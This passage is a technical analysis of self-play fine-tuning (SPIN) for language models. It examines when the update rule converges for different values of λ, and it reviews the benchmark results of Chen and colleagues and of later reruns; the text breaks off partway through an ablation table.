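The constant $c_t$ makes the new probabilities add up to one and is the same for every answer to a prompt. It cancels when we subtract one answer's gap from another's, so each exact round multiplies the difference between any two gaps by $1-1/\lambda$. After $n$ rounds the factor is $(1-1/\lambda)^n$.

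If λ is above 1, the factor lies between 0 and 1, and the model approaches the human distribution without overshooting. At λ = 1 the factor is zero, and the model reaches the human distribution in one round. Below 1 the factor is negative, so the model overshoots, and answers that were too rare become too common and vice versa. The model still converges if λ is above 1/2, because each error is smaller than the last. At λ = 1/2 the errors stay the same size and the model alternates between two distributions forever, and below 1/2 the errors grow.

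Suppose demonstrators give answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model starts at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its forward KL divergence is 0.047 nats. The table shows the result of one exact round for several values of λ.

| λ | Factor per round | Model after one round (A, B, C) | Forward KL | Further rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.582, 0.302, 0.116 | 0.031 | Converge slowly |
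| 2 | 0.5 | 0.554, 0.303, 0.143 | 0.013 | Halve the gap each time |
| 1 | 0 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0 | Change nothing |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.460, 0.293, 0.246 | 0.006 | Converge from alternating sides |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.373, 0.269, 0.358 | 0.063 | Return to the start, then repeat |
| 0.1 | −9 | 0.001, 0.003, 0.996 | 4.2 | Diverge |

With λ = 0.1, about 99.6% of the probability goes to C, the answer that demonstrators give least often. C has the highest density ratio because demonstrators gave it twice as often as the model did. In the second round, A receives all but about one part in four million of the probability, and C's share falls to around $6\times10^{-32}$. A diverging run of this kind puts nearly all the probability on a single answer in every round, but the answer changes each time.

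A model that starts close to the target can still move far from it within a few rounds. A model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.501, 0.3 and 0.199 is almost indistinguishable from the demonstrators, but three exact rounds with λ = 0.1 would put about 95% of its probability on C.

In their Remark 5.5, Chen and colleagues argue from the same update rule that training "naturally converges" to the human distribution. They reason that a round tends to raise the probability of answers the model gives too rarely and lower the probability of those it gives too often. This is right about the direction of the change, but convergence also depends on its size. They note that a smaller λ allows larger changes, and they recommend raising λ for stability as the model nears the target. However, the recursion shows that the choice of λ matters throughout training. The factor is the same at every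 distance from the target, so under the exact rule a fixed λ below 1/2 fails to converge from any starting point except the target.

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for λ of at least 1, which agrees with this. It shows that each exact round multiplies the forward KL divergence by at most $1-1/\lambda$. In the example with λ = 2, this guarantees that the divergence falls from 0.047 to at most 0.024, and it actually falls to 0.013. The proof fails for λ below 1 because it relies on the function $r^{1/\lambda}$ being concave. Between 1/2 and 1, the log gaps still shrink, but the divergence can rise at first. With λ = 0.51, it rises from 0.047 to 0.058 in the first round but the run eventually converges, so a single bad round doesn't prove divergence.

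Li and colleagues also prove a more general result for a variant with a linear loss and bounded scores. The result applies to the average of the models from all rounds, but developers use the last model, which Li and colleagues leave to future work. The average and the last model can behave very differently. With λ = 1/2 in the example, the model keeps alternating between divergences of 0.047 and 0.063. The average of its two distributions is about 0.487, 0.284 and 0.229, with a divergence of 0.0025.

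### The values of λ in the SPIN experiments

Chen and colleagues call this parameter β in the appendix on their experiments. They set it to 0.1 for the first three of their four rounds and raised it to 5.0 for the last.

| Round | λ | Factor under the exact rule | Peak learning rate | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −9 | 0.0000005 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −9 | 0.0000005 | 100,000 |
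| 3 | 0.1 | −9 | 0.0000001 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0.0000001 | 100,000 |

The first three rounds are far below the threshold of 1/2, and only the fourth is above it. If all four had followed the exact rule, together they would have multiplied every difference in log gap by about −583. The first round alone would have ruined the model. An answer that was ten times too rare relative to another would have become a billion times too common. But the model kept writing sensible answers and its average benchmark score rose in every round, so the training cannot have followed the exact rule.

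Chen and colleagues took the value 0.1 from the Alignment Handbook, a library of training recipes on which they built their code, and their released code uses it by default. In DPO, λ has no thresholds to cross, because there is no human distribution for the model to overshoot. An exact DPO solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is a reward inferred from the rankings, so a smaller λ only gives the reward more influence. The thresholds appear only when the reward is itself the log density ratio, as in SPIN.

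Switching λ to 5.0 makes the fourth round hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues took its very small gain in benchmark scores as a sign that the model had reached a limit. But at this setting even an exact round removes only a fifth of the gap, so we should expect a small change whether or not the model is near the human distribution.

There was another departure from the theory. From the second round on, half of the negative examples came from the previous round's samples, while the loss still measured changes from the newest model. For small gaps, and leaving out the constant, the recursion becomes

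$$g_{t+1}\approx g_t-\frac{1}{2\lambda}\,(g_t+g_{t-1})$$

Reusing old samples leaves the condition for convergence at λ > 1/2 but changes how fast the gap shrinks or grows. With λ = 1, the gap shrinks by about 30% per round on average instead of disappearing in one round. With λ = 0.1, it grows by a factor of about 2.2 per round in the long run, instead of nine.

### Why a real run need not follow the rule

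The most likely reason Chen and colleagues' model did not degenerate is that training stopped long before the loss reached its minimum. The first round ran for two epochs with 64 pairs per update, which comes to about 1,560 updates. Their optimiser, RMSProp, rescales each gradient, so an update changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate. The whole round could therefore move a parameter by no more than about 0.0008.

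Rescaling also changes what λ does. At the start of a round, λ multiplies every gradient by the same amount, and RMSProp mostly cancels this. After that, λ mainly sets the margin at which the loss begins to level off. The gradient from a pair falls to half its initial strength at a margin of 11 nats if λ is 0.1, but at only 0.22 nats if λ is 5. A small λ therefore allows the model to move far without forcing it to, and how far it moves depends on the learning rate and the number of updates.

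It helps to describe a round by the exponent that it actually reaches. Suppose, as a simplification, that training moves the model along the path

$$p\;\propto\;p_t\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}}{p_t}\right)^{a}$$

with $a$ rising from 0 toward $1/\lambda$. The round then multiplies differences in log gap by $1-a$. With λ = 0.1 the path ends at $a=10$, but it passes through the human distribution at $a=1$, a tenth of the way along. A run that stops there has converged despite its λ. If it stops a fifth of the way along, at $a=2$, it alternates, and beyond that it diverges. On this view, early stopping is part of what makes SPIN work, and a learning rate that suits one model or dataset may carry another past the target.

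Some evidence suggests training can go much further. Li and colleagues ran SPIN with its recommended settings and found that the size of the gradient fell from about $10^4$ to about $10^{-4}$. If the whole fall came from the loss levelling off, and λ was 0.1, the margins on the training pairs must have reached about 190 nats. For comparison, the average margin after a round is $a$ times the sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences. If each divergence were 30 nats, which is plausible for long answers, the model would match the demonstrators at an average margin of 60 nats and start to diverge at 120. The 190-nat estimate is rough and applies only to pairs the model had trained on, where large margins may reflect memorisation, with much smaller changes to answers on new prompts.

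Memorisation matters because the exact rule assumes unlimited samples. With a finite set of long answers, hardly any text appears as both a positive and a negative example. Nothing in the data then stops the margins from growing, so the training loss has no minimum at any finite margin, whatever λ is. Similarities between answers and the decision to stop training have to limit the margins, as the balance between $a$ and $b$ does in the proof.

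Finally, the network may be unable to represent $p_{\text{data}}$, a case that Theorem 5.2 excludes by assumption. The first update of a round is then zero on average wherever the SFT gradient is. If the scores that go into the softmax are linear in the parameters, the SPIN loss is convex, and the best SFT model is its global minimum for the next round. That model is therefore a fixed point for every λ, even though a good classifier could still distinguish its answers from the demonstrators'. In a real network, whose scores are not linear in its parameters, the best SFT model is at least a point where the average gradient is zero. In both cases, exact self-contrastive training provides no average gradient to move the network beyond the best SFT model, and a run that stays there has stalled without matching the demonstrators.

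### Measuring which regime a run is in

The exponent $a$ can be estimated without knowing the minimum of the loss. Before a round, a separate classifier is trained on equal numbers of answers from the demonstrators and the current model, and is used to estimate the log gap for any answer. After the round, the demonstrators and the old model answer new prompts not used in training. The old and new models give exact probabilities for these answers, so the change in log-probability does not have to be estimated. Within each prompt, the slope of this change against the estimated gap is $a$. A slope near 0 means that the round has done little to close the gap. Between 0 and 1, the model moves toward the human distribution without passing it. Between 1 and 2, it overshoots but gets closer, and above 2 it ends up further away than it started.

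Random error in the classifier's estimated gaps makes the slope too small, but if the two distributions barely overlap, the classifier tends to underestimate large gaps, which makes the slope too big. An estimated slope of 1.3 would therefore be inconclusive, but a slope of 5 would be strong evidence of overshoot. If the points don't lie near any line, the round has done something other than rescale the gap, so the recursion doesn't describe it.

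A simpler check is to run the same classifier on the new model's samples. In the three-answer example, the average log density ratio is −0.040 for the old model's answers and 0.047 for the demonstrators'. After an exact round with λ = 2, the new model's answers average −0.002, still below the demonstrators'. With λ = 0.5 they average 0.180, and with λ = 0.1 they average 0.690. If a classifier trained before the round gives the new model's answers a higher average than the demonstrators', the model has overshot. It might also have found text that the classifier scores too high, so someone should read the samples too. This check doesn't show whether an overshoot is harmless or growing, which requires the slope or another round. Chen and colleagues report neither measurement, so their benchmark scores don't show whether any of their rounds overshot.

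## The SPIN experiments: early gains and a plateau

Chen and colleagues ran SPIN for four rounds on a 7-billion-parameter model, and its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. About four fifths of the gain came in the first two rounds. It is less clear whether the model stopped improving because it had reached its demonstrators' distribution. It is also less clear why it improved at all, since the first step of a round is, in expectation, only a scaled-down SFT step.

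### The model and its demonstrators

The starting model, zephyr-7b-sft-full, is Mistral-7B after one epoch (one pass over the data) of SFT on UltraChat200k, which contains about 200,000 dialogues. Chen and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts at random from the same set and kept only the first question and answer of each dialogue, so the model had already trained on every positive example before SPIN began. Each round lasted two epochs. They estimate that all four rounds took about 36 hours on eight A100 processors, including less than six hours to generate answers.

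The SPIN paper calls the data human-annotated, but OpenAI's Turbo APIs generated the UltraChat dialogues, so the "human" distribution in this experiment is another language model's. The proofs still hold, because the theory allows any demonstrator, but the results have to be interpreted differently. SPIN's main attraction is that it needs no feedback from a stronger model, yet here a stronger model wrote all the positive examples, and some of the gain may be ordinary imitation of that model. The target was probably also easier to match than human writing, because it was produced by a network much like the one in training, and a single chatbot's answers tend to vary less than those of thousands of people.

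### Scores over four rounds

The six benchmarks come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face. ARC has school science questions, MMLU has exam questions from many subjects, and GSM8K has grade-school mathematics problems. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common falsehoods. In Winogrande, the model must identify what a pronoun refers to, and in HellaSwag it must choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. Chen and colleagues number their rounds from zero, so their "iteration 3" is the fourth round here.

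| Model | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | ARC | HellaSwag | Winogrande | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.41 | 82.85 | 74.19 | 60.92 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 63.40 | 84.38 | 72.69 | 60.03 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 65.19 | 84.96 | 72.30 | 59.34 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 65.96 | 85.41 | 73.56 | 59.93 |
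| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 65.87 | 85.54 | 73.72 | 59.99 |
| One more SFT epoch | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.76 | 81.69 | 75.77 | 57.89 |
| DPO | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 63.65 | 84.44 | 72.61 | 58.52 |

The average benchmark score rose by 2.66 points in the first round, then by 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 in the next three. GSM8K and TruthfulQA accounted for 78% of the total gain, while Winogrande and MMLU ended slightly below where they started. TruthfulQA stopped improving after the second round.

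UltraChat is a collection of general conversations, so a jump of more than eight points on GSM8K in one round is unlikely to reflect new mathematical knowledge. More likely, the model became better at using knowledge it already had, as Wu and colleagues found for a different kind of self-training. The TruthfulQA gain may come partly from the demonstrators' habit of disclaiming knowledge, which the model learned in the first round. For example, its new answer to the Southampton question left out the percentages and began with a disclaimer that it had no access to current statistics.

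GSM8K is also the only one of the six tests for which the model writes out an answer. On the others, the evaluation software compares the probabilities the model gives to a list of options. A model can improve at this without generating better text, and SPIN is supposed to bring the generated text closer to the demonstrators'.

MT-Bench tests generated text by having a strong model grade answers in multi-turn conversations on a scale of one to ten. The score rose from 5.94 to 6.46, 6.65 and 6.78 over the first three rounds, passing the 6.57 of Vicuna-13B, a chatbot almost twice the size. Other tests moved less. Accuracy on causal judgment rose from 56.15% to 59.36% over the same rounds, but accuracy on a test of sports knowledge fell from 96.0% to 94.4%.

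### Comparison with preference training

Chen and colleagues compared SPIN with a model trained from the same SFT checkpoint with DPO, using about 62,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had rated. The DPO model averaged 61.31, which is between SPIN's averages after its first and second rounds. SPIN's lead after the second round came mostly from GSM8K and ARC. The two models tied on TruthfulQA, and the DPO model was slightly ahead on Winogrande.

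This is a good result for a method that collected no new preference data. But an OpenAI model wrote SPIN's positive examples and another rated DPO's pairs, so the experiment doesn't compare learning with and without a stronger model.

They also applied DPO to the model from the fourth round. TruthfulQA rose from 54.90 to 60.07 and Winogrande from 73.72 to 78.06, while GSM8K fell by about a point. They give the new average as 64.05, but the six scores in their table average 64.74, so one of these numbers must be a misprint. Either way, the network could score higher than it did at the end of SPIN. This doesn't show that SPIN had stopped short of its target, because DPO trains the model toward answers that GPT-4 prefers, and a model that already matched its demonstrators could raise its scores by moving away from them.

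### What the ablations can explain

SPIN's advantage over SFT could come from extra training on the demonstrators' answers, from less overfitting (because the pairwise loss levels off), from the negative examples in the later steps of a round, or from refreshing those examples every round. Chen and colleagues ran ablations, which change one part of a method at a time, that provide evidence about some of these explanations.

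More SFT on the same data brought little or no gain. When Mistral-7B was trained on UltraChat200k for three epochs, the second and third added less than one point to its average score. Training SPIN's starting model for one more epoch lowered its average by 0.91 points, with losses of about three points each on ARC and MMLU. This is evidence against the idea that more exposure to the answers is enough to produce SPIN's gains. But SFT usually uses a much higher learning rate than SPIN's 0.0000005, and a high rate can itself harm the model. A closer control would run SFT on the same 50,000 answers with SPIN's optimiser and learning rate.

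The SPIN experiments also varied the size of the first round, using 14,000, 26,000 and 50,000 pairs for one epoch each. More pairs gave better scores. But at 64 pairs per update, these runs had about 219, 406 and 781 updates, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more varied examples from that of longer training.

In the most informative ablation, training continued on the first round's pairs for more epochs. Most of the gain came in the first two epochs. After that, the scores barely rose but didn't fall, and they never reached the second round's scores. The absence of a decline supports the overfitting explanation, since the starting model got worse with just one more epoch of SFT.

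Chen and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds are necessary. The second round did produce a gain that extra epochs did not, but it differed from them in three ways. It used new negative examples, 100,000 pairs instead of 50,000, and a new frozen copy, which resets every margin to zero and restores every pair's gradient to full strength. *SPACE*'s experiments suggest that new samples matter, though under a different loss. An experiment that reset the frozen copy but kept the old negative examples could separate the causes in SPIN.

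None of these experiments tests whether the model needs its own answers at all. One way to find out would be to drop the negative examples and keep everything else, including the levelling-off, with the loss

$$\log\left(1+e^{-\lambda\log\left(p_\theta(y)/p_{\text{old}}(y)\right)}\right)$$

for each demonstrator's answer $y$. Its first gradient is $\lambda/2$ times that of SFT, exactly as in SPIN. If this version did as well over a whole round, the advantage over SFT would lie in the shape of the loss and the small steps, and the contrast with the model's own text would be unnecessary.

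### Negative examples from two models

*Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* points out that the released SPIN code mixes the previous round's samples into the negative examples, a step the published algorithm leaves out. Chen and colleagues confirm this in their notes on the code, and their paper mentions the extra data when describing the experiments.

The mixture changes the result that SPIN's first expected step is an SFT step. The following argument is original. At the start of a later round, the average of $\nabla\log p_\theta$ over the newest model's answers is still zero, but over the previous model's answers it is not. The expected gradient of the loss becomes

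$$\mathbb{E}\,\nabla\ell=\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(-\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\nabla\log p_\theta+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{t-1}}\nabla\log p_\theta\right)$$

where $p_{t-1}$ is the model before the newest one. The second term pushes the model further from where it was a round ago, much as momentum keeps a ball rolling. Suppose one round has lowered the probability of some answer from 50% to 30%, and demonstrators also give it 30% of the time. SFT would leave this answer alone. In SPIN with mixed samples, the answer still makes up 50% of the older half of the negative examples, so the average update lowers its probability further.

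This lets SPIN keep changing the model where SFT has stalled, which may be part of why its later rounds helped. But it also means the model doesn't stop changing as soon as it matches the demonstrators. If the newest model has no gap left and the one before it had a small log gap $g_{t-1}$, the recursion for mixed samples gives a new gap of about $-g_{t-1}/(2\lambda)$. At λ = 0.1 that is five times the old gap, with the sign reversed. An exact round leaves the model unchanged only if the last two models both match the demonstrators. Real rounds stop well short of the exact solution, so they push the model in the same direction but less far.

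Some evidence suggests that the mixture matters in practice. The same paper on regularisation tested both kinds of sampling with a slightly modified loss on a smaller model, gemma-2b. Between the first and third rounds, the leaderboard average rose from 46.65 to 47.60 with mixed samples, but only from 46.63 to 46.69 with samples from one model. The first round was the same in both cases, yet the two GSM8K scores after it differed by 1.13 points, so differences of about a point on a single benchmark can be due to chance. The overall comparison also rests on one run of each kind.

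### The same models under other evaluation software

Hugging Face also tested the released models with the leaderboard's own software. Its *Adding Evaluation Results* lists the starting model's scores. Chen and colleagues' group, UCLA-AGI, published the trained models with their leaderboard scores in *zephyr-7b-sft-full-SPIN-iter0* (first round), *zephyr-7b-sft-full-spin-iter1* (second) and *zephyr-7b-sft-full-spin-iter3* (fourth). Hugging Face hosts a similar page for the third.

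| Model | Average in the paper | Average on the leaderboard | GSM8K in the paper | GSM8K on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 57.56 | 26.76 | 28.73 |
| Round 1 | 60.80 | 62.37 | 35.10 | 36.69 |
| Round 2 | 62.12 | 62.86 | 35.78 | 30.86 |
| Round 3 | 62.97 | 63.54 | 38.06 | 32.75 |
| Round 4 | 63.16 | 63.70 | 38.97 | 34.19 |

The leaderboard results also show an overall improvement, but its timing differs from the paper's. The score rose by 4.81 points in the first round and by only 1.33 in the other three combined. GSM8K fell by almost six points in the second round and never recovered, although in the paper it rose in every round. Chen and colleagues warn that scores depend on the version of the evaluation software but expect the trend to stay the same, which it did not for GSM8K. The cause may be differences in how the software prompts the model or extracts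 its written answers. Because the GSM8K results differ so much for the same models, they are poor evidence for steady improvement, yet GSM8K accounts for 41% of the gain in the paper.

The first-round gain on the leaderboard is also uncertain, because the starting model's score may come from a different version of the model. Chen and colleagues note that the public checkpoint changed after their experiments, and according to the title of one GitHub issue for their code, the updated checkpoint shows a large drop on GSM8K. In April 2024 they also found that the training data they had released was incorrect, and replaced it. Runs that used the earlier files therefore did not repeat the original experiment.

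The closest independent rerun is in NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN)*, a guide to its own version of the method. With the same base model and 50,000 examples, one round of one epoch did better than the published recipe, and later rounds didn't improve the results. NVIDIA suggests that this may be because its code doesn't reuse the previous round's samples. HoangTran223's more recent *SPIN Qwen3-4B (UltraChat50k)* has one finished round and no scores. Both used UltraChat, whose answers weren't written by people, so neither tests SPIN on human text.

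Wang and Zhao's *Recipe* describes software that uses the name SPIN for a different method. It generates several answers to each mathematics problem and ranks them by a rule, so the positive examples are the model's own better answers, and there is no fixed distribution of demonstrations for the model to match.

### A limit or a stall

Chen and colleagues interpreted the shrinking gains as a sign that the model had "reached a limiting point". But the third round used a fifth of the second round's learning rate for the same number of updates, so it could move the parameters only about a fifth as far. It still achieved 64% of the second round's gain, which suggests that the model was not running out of room to improve.

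The gain then fell from 0.85 to 0.19 in the fourth round, but the increase in λ to 5.0 could explain that drop on its own. A fourth round at λ = 0.1 would have shown whether the model or the higher λ caused the drop.

The fourth round's gain in the average is also too small to mean much. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so an accuracy of 38% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The round's 0.91-point gain on GSM8K is within that error, and without it the average would have risen by only 0.04 points.

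Even a real plateau could mean either that the model had reached the demonstrators' distribution or that it had stalled. The sample answers in Chen and colleagues' paper suggest that some differences remained. One question asks how the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, compares with that of its neighbours. The demonstrator's answer says that it has no access to the latest data and recommends official statistics. After the third round, the model's answer opens with the same disclaimer but then cites a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC and gives growth forecasts of 2.3% for Horsham and 2.8% for the south-east of England. The model had learned how the demonstrators begin such answers, but not that they decline to guess. If this happened often, a classifier could use it to tell the two sources apart, but one example can't show how often it happened.

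Running the Turbo models on MT-Bench would be an easy check. A model that matched their distribution on those prompts would get about the same score, so a clear difference would rule out a match, though equal scores wouldn't prove one. A more direct test would measure the log-probability the model assigns to demonstrators' answers it has never seen. UltraChat contains about 1.4 million dialogues, so there are plenty of unused answers, but they would need the same filtering as the training set. Chen and colleagues have released the models from all four rounds, so researchers can still measure whether each round brought the model closer to its demonstrators.

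## Runs that stall or decline after the second round

Researchers in three later papers reran SPIN as a baseline, and none of their six runs kept improving to the end. They offer two explanations, that the loss stops depending on the model as the model approaches its demonstrators, and that the two responses in each pair start out too far apart for training to change much. Neither explanation fits the loss SPIN uses, and most of the declines are no larger than the differences between two runs of the same experiment.

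### Six reruns

*SPACE* and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) share six authors. Both started SPIN separately from Chen and colleagues' model, here called Zephyr-7B, and from plain Mistral-7B, which has had no SFT. They used 50,000 UltraChat examples and ran five rounds. *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2025) started from a Llama model and a Mistral model after SFT on UltraChat200k, and ran four rounds on 20,000 examples. The papers use different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

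| Run | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, *SPACE* | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Zephyr-7B, *SPACE* | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| Mistral-7B, Wang and colleagues | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.52 | 42.30 | 41.30 | 42.32 |
| Zephyr-7B, Wang and colleagues | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
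| Llama-3.2-3B, Yang and colleagues | 51.4 | 51.6 | 51.9 | 51.8 | 51.7 | – |
| Zephyr-7B, Yang and colleagues | 58.7 | 59.6 | 59.0 | 58.6 | 58.6 | – |

None of these scores has an error bar, and no paper reports repeating a run with a different random seed. The two papers from Wang's group both show a peak at round 3, but these peaks are a single measurement. On all eight benchmarks the papers share, the third-round scores for Zephyr-7B match to two decimal places, although the scores in every other round differ. Separate training runs wouldn't produce that, so either both tables describe the same third-round model or someone reused a row.

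The other rounds roughly show how much SPIN varies from run to run. After five rounds, Zephyr-7B scored 11.75 in one paper and 22.88 in the other on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions such as a minimum word count. Its average on the eight shared benchmarks fell from its peak by 1.3 points in one paper and 0.3 in the other. Mistral-7B had identical starting scores in both papers, but after the second round it scored 32.85 on GSM8K in *SPACE* and 39.67 in the later paper.

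The averages in the first four rows fall by between 0.3 and 1.0 points from their peaks, and a seven-point difference on one of the ten benchmarks moves an average by 0.7. Measuring from the best of five noisy scores also makes the later scores look like a decline. In the Mistral-7B run from *SPACE*, GSM8K accounts for almost three quarters of the fall. Without GSM8K, the last three rounds average 50.3, 50.1 and 50.1. I therefore read these runs as noisy plateaus, although Zephyr-7B's initial gain of two to three points is probably real.

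Wang and colleagues also used only newly sampled answers in each round, whereas Chen and colleagues carried over half of theirs from the round before. Neither of the group's papers lists λ or the learning rate among SPIN's settings, so the exact update rule can't be used to predict the results of these runs.

### The argument from a vanishing gap

In both papers, Wang's group traces the decline to the loss itself, which becomes constant when the two answers in a pair are identical. That is true of a single pair, but the average loss is not constant when the human and model distributions are equal. Suppose the demonstrators and the model both answer A half the time and B half the time. Half of the pairs then contain the same answer twice and have no effect on training. In a quarter of the pairs A is the positive example and B the negative one, and in another quarter the roles are reversed.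 If λ is 1 and the model's probability for A rises from 50% to 73%, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31 on the pairs where A is the positive example, but rises to 1.31 on those where B is. The average over all pairs rises from 0.693 to 0.753. Any other change to the model's probabilities also raises it, by the same symmetry that makes the human distribution a fixed point of SPIN.

The argument holds with a linear loss such as $\ell(s)=1-s$. The model loses on one kind of pair whatever it gains on the other, so the average is 1 for every model. The argument also holds for the formula *SPACE* gives for SPIN, which subtracts a loss on the model's answer from a loss on the demonstrator's answer, because the averages of these two losses cancel when the distributions match. But SPIN subtracts the scores first and then applies the loss once, as in the formula Wang and colleagues give in the later paper.

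A model's answers rarely match the reference exactly in open-ended chat, but they often do in spreadsheet formulas. *FormulaSPIN* (Xie, 2026) applies a modified SPIN to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that turns requests into formulas. After SFT, the model already reproduced the reference formula exactly for about 68% of test requests. Xie discarded identical pairs, which contribute no gradient. Training on the remaining pairs raised exact matches to 70.1% after one round and 74.9% by the end, averaged over three random seeds. A large share of identical pairs leaves less to learn from, but it didn't destabilise training in this case.

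### Random error near the human distribution

A better reason to expect trouble near the fixed point is that the average gradient shrinks to zero there, but its random error does not. In the example with A and B, a batch of 64 pairs would on average contain 16 that favour A and 16 that favour B, but a split of 19 and 13 would not be unusual. Training to the minimum on that batch would raise the probability of A to 59% if λ is 1, and to 98% if λ is 0.1. Both changes are entirely error, because the true distributions are equal.

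The effect over many rounds follows from another original derivation. Assume that the network can represent $p_{\text{data}}$, that every round reaches the minimum of its loss, and that there is enough data for the usual large-sample approximations. Each round uses the same demonstrators' answers and an equal number of new samples from the model. If $\delta_t$ is the error in the parameters, then close to the target

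$$\delta_{t+1}\approx\left(1-\frac1\lambda\right)\delta_t+\frac1\lambda\,(e-e'_t)$$

Here $e$ is the error that SFT would make on the same demonstrators' answers, and $e'_t$ is a new error of the same typical size from the model's samples. For λ above 1/2, the parameters end up fluctuating around the SFT solution, and the variance of their total error is

$$\frac{2\lambda}{2\lambda-1}$$

times the variance for SFT. The factor is 1.1 for λ = 5, 2 for λ = 1 and 3 for λ = 0.75. The value for λ = 1 agrees with the doubling that Gutmann and Hyvärinen found for noise-contrastive estimation. At 1/2 and below, the error grows without limit even if the model starts exactly at the human distribution.

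The factors are only a guide, because large networks have far more parameters than SPIN has pairs and real rounds stop early. But they show that a run could reach its target and then move around it, with benchmark scores rising and falling from one round to the next, much like those in the Zephyr-7B rows of the table.

Other measurements suggest that Zephyr-7B had not reached its target. Wang and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of the demonstrators' answers and the model's own during the first three rounds of SPIN. In the second and third rounds, the demonstrators' answers had lower log-probabilities. If the two distributions had matched, the average log-probabilities would have been equal at the start of each round. Training on the pairs raises the log-probabilities of the demonstrators' answers relative to the model's, so the difference was presumably larger when each round began.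 Sampling at a low temperature could produce a similar difference, since it favours answers to which the model assigns high probability. But if the model was sampled without such adjustments, its distribution still differed from the demonstrators' in the round with the best scores.

### Little change, far from the demonstrators

Yang and colleagues used the same kind of measurement to look for the cause of the plateau, plotting the log-probabilities of the demonstrators' answers, the model's answers from one round and its answers from the next. After the first round, the two plots for the model's answers were nearly identical, and both remained far from the plot for the demonstrators' answers.

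The distance from the demonstrators is good evidence that the model had not matched their distribution, because equal distributions would give equal plots. The similarity between rounds is weaker evidence that the model had stopped changing, since very different texts can have the same log-probability, and the text did change. Yang and colleagues also used three measures of similarity to compare the answers from their Zephyr-7B run with the demonstrators' answers to the same prompts.

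| Measure | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.099 | 0.115 | 0.088 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared subsequence) | 0.320 | 0.273 | 0.274 | 0.299 | 0.274 |
| SBERT (similarity of meaning) | 0.788 | 0.769 | 0.764 | 0.778 | 0.736 |

Similarity fell in the first round, partly recovered by the third, and fell again in the fourth, never returning to its level before SPIN. GPT-4o-mini's average rating of the answers also fell, from 82.66 out of 100 to about 79. Similarity to a single reference answer is a crude measure of distance between distributions, and a change in answer length could affect it. Still, these results suggest that the model kept changing without getting closer to the target distribution.

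Yang and colleagues blame a "large initial margin" between the positive and negative examples, which they argue makes the loss small, so training changes the model little. But their plots show differences in log-probability, while SPIN's margin measures changes in log-probability since the frozen copy, so every pair starts a round with a margin of zero. For example, if the model's log-probability is −200 for the demonstrator's answer and −100 for its own, the frozen copy initially gives the same two values, and the difference of 100 cancels. The distance between the answers therefore doesn't reduce the gradient at the start of a round.

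The gradient can weaken later in the round, once training has separated the pairs, and three epochs on the same pairs may well be enough to separate them. This could explain why progress slows within a round, but not why successive rounds achieve so little, because each new frozen copy resets the margins.

Cancellation between pairs is a more likely cause. If earlier SFT on the same data has converged, individual pairs still produce large gradients at the start of a round, but these mostly cancel out, leaving a small average. If Yang and colleagues are right, the gradient from each pair should itself be small. Checking this requires only the model and one round's pairs.

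### Trainable noise

To shrink the supposed initial margin, Yang and colleagues add noise to the frozen copy when it scores a negative example. A small added layer takes the copy's internal state at each token and predicts how much noise to add to each word's score before the softmax. The noise averages zero, but it usually lowers the probability of the token that the model generated. The negative example then appears to have gained probability since the copy was made, so the margin starts below zero.

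Each training step updates both the model, to widen the margin, and the noise layer, to narrow it. A penalty on the variance keeps the noise from drowning out the scores.

Under SPIN's loss, a pair's gradient weight is λ/2 at a margin of zero and never exceeds λ, so noise can at most double the initial gradient. The optimiser, RMSProp, also largely cancels any change that affects all pairs equally. The noise probably has more effect by keeping pairs from levelling off so soon and by giving some pairs more weight than others.

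Unequal weights also shift the fixed point of training. If the noise affects some negative examples more than others, training lowers the probability of those answers more strongly, even when the model gives them exactly as often as the demonstrators do. A model that matched $p_{\text{data}}$ would then generally move away from it.

The full method combines noise with relabelling. GPT-4o-mini rates both answers, and the better one becomes the positive example. Relabelling matters because GPT-4o-mini rated about 30% of the model's answers at least as highly as the demonstrators'. Zephyr-7B's average rose from 58.7 to 61.2 with the full method, but ended at 58.6 with SPIN. The Llama model reached 52.8, compared with 51.7 with SPIN. The log-probabilities of positive and negative examples also overlapped more each round, but relabelling produces some of that overlap by itself because it puts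 the model's own answers among the positive examples.

An ablation on Zephyr-7B separates the parts, using SPIN's model from each round as the base.

| Method | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 59.0 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
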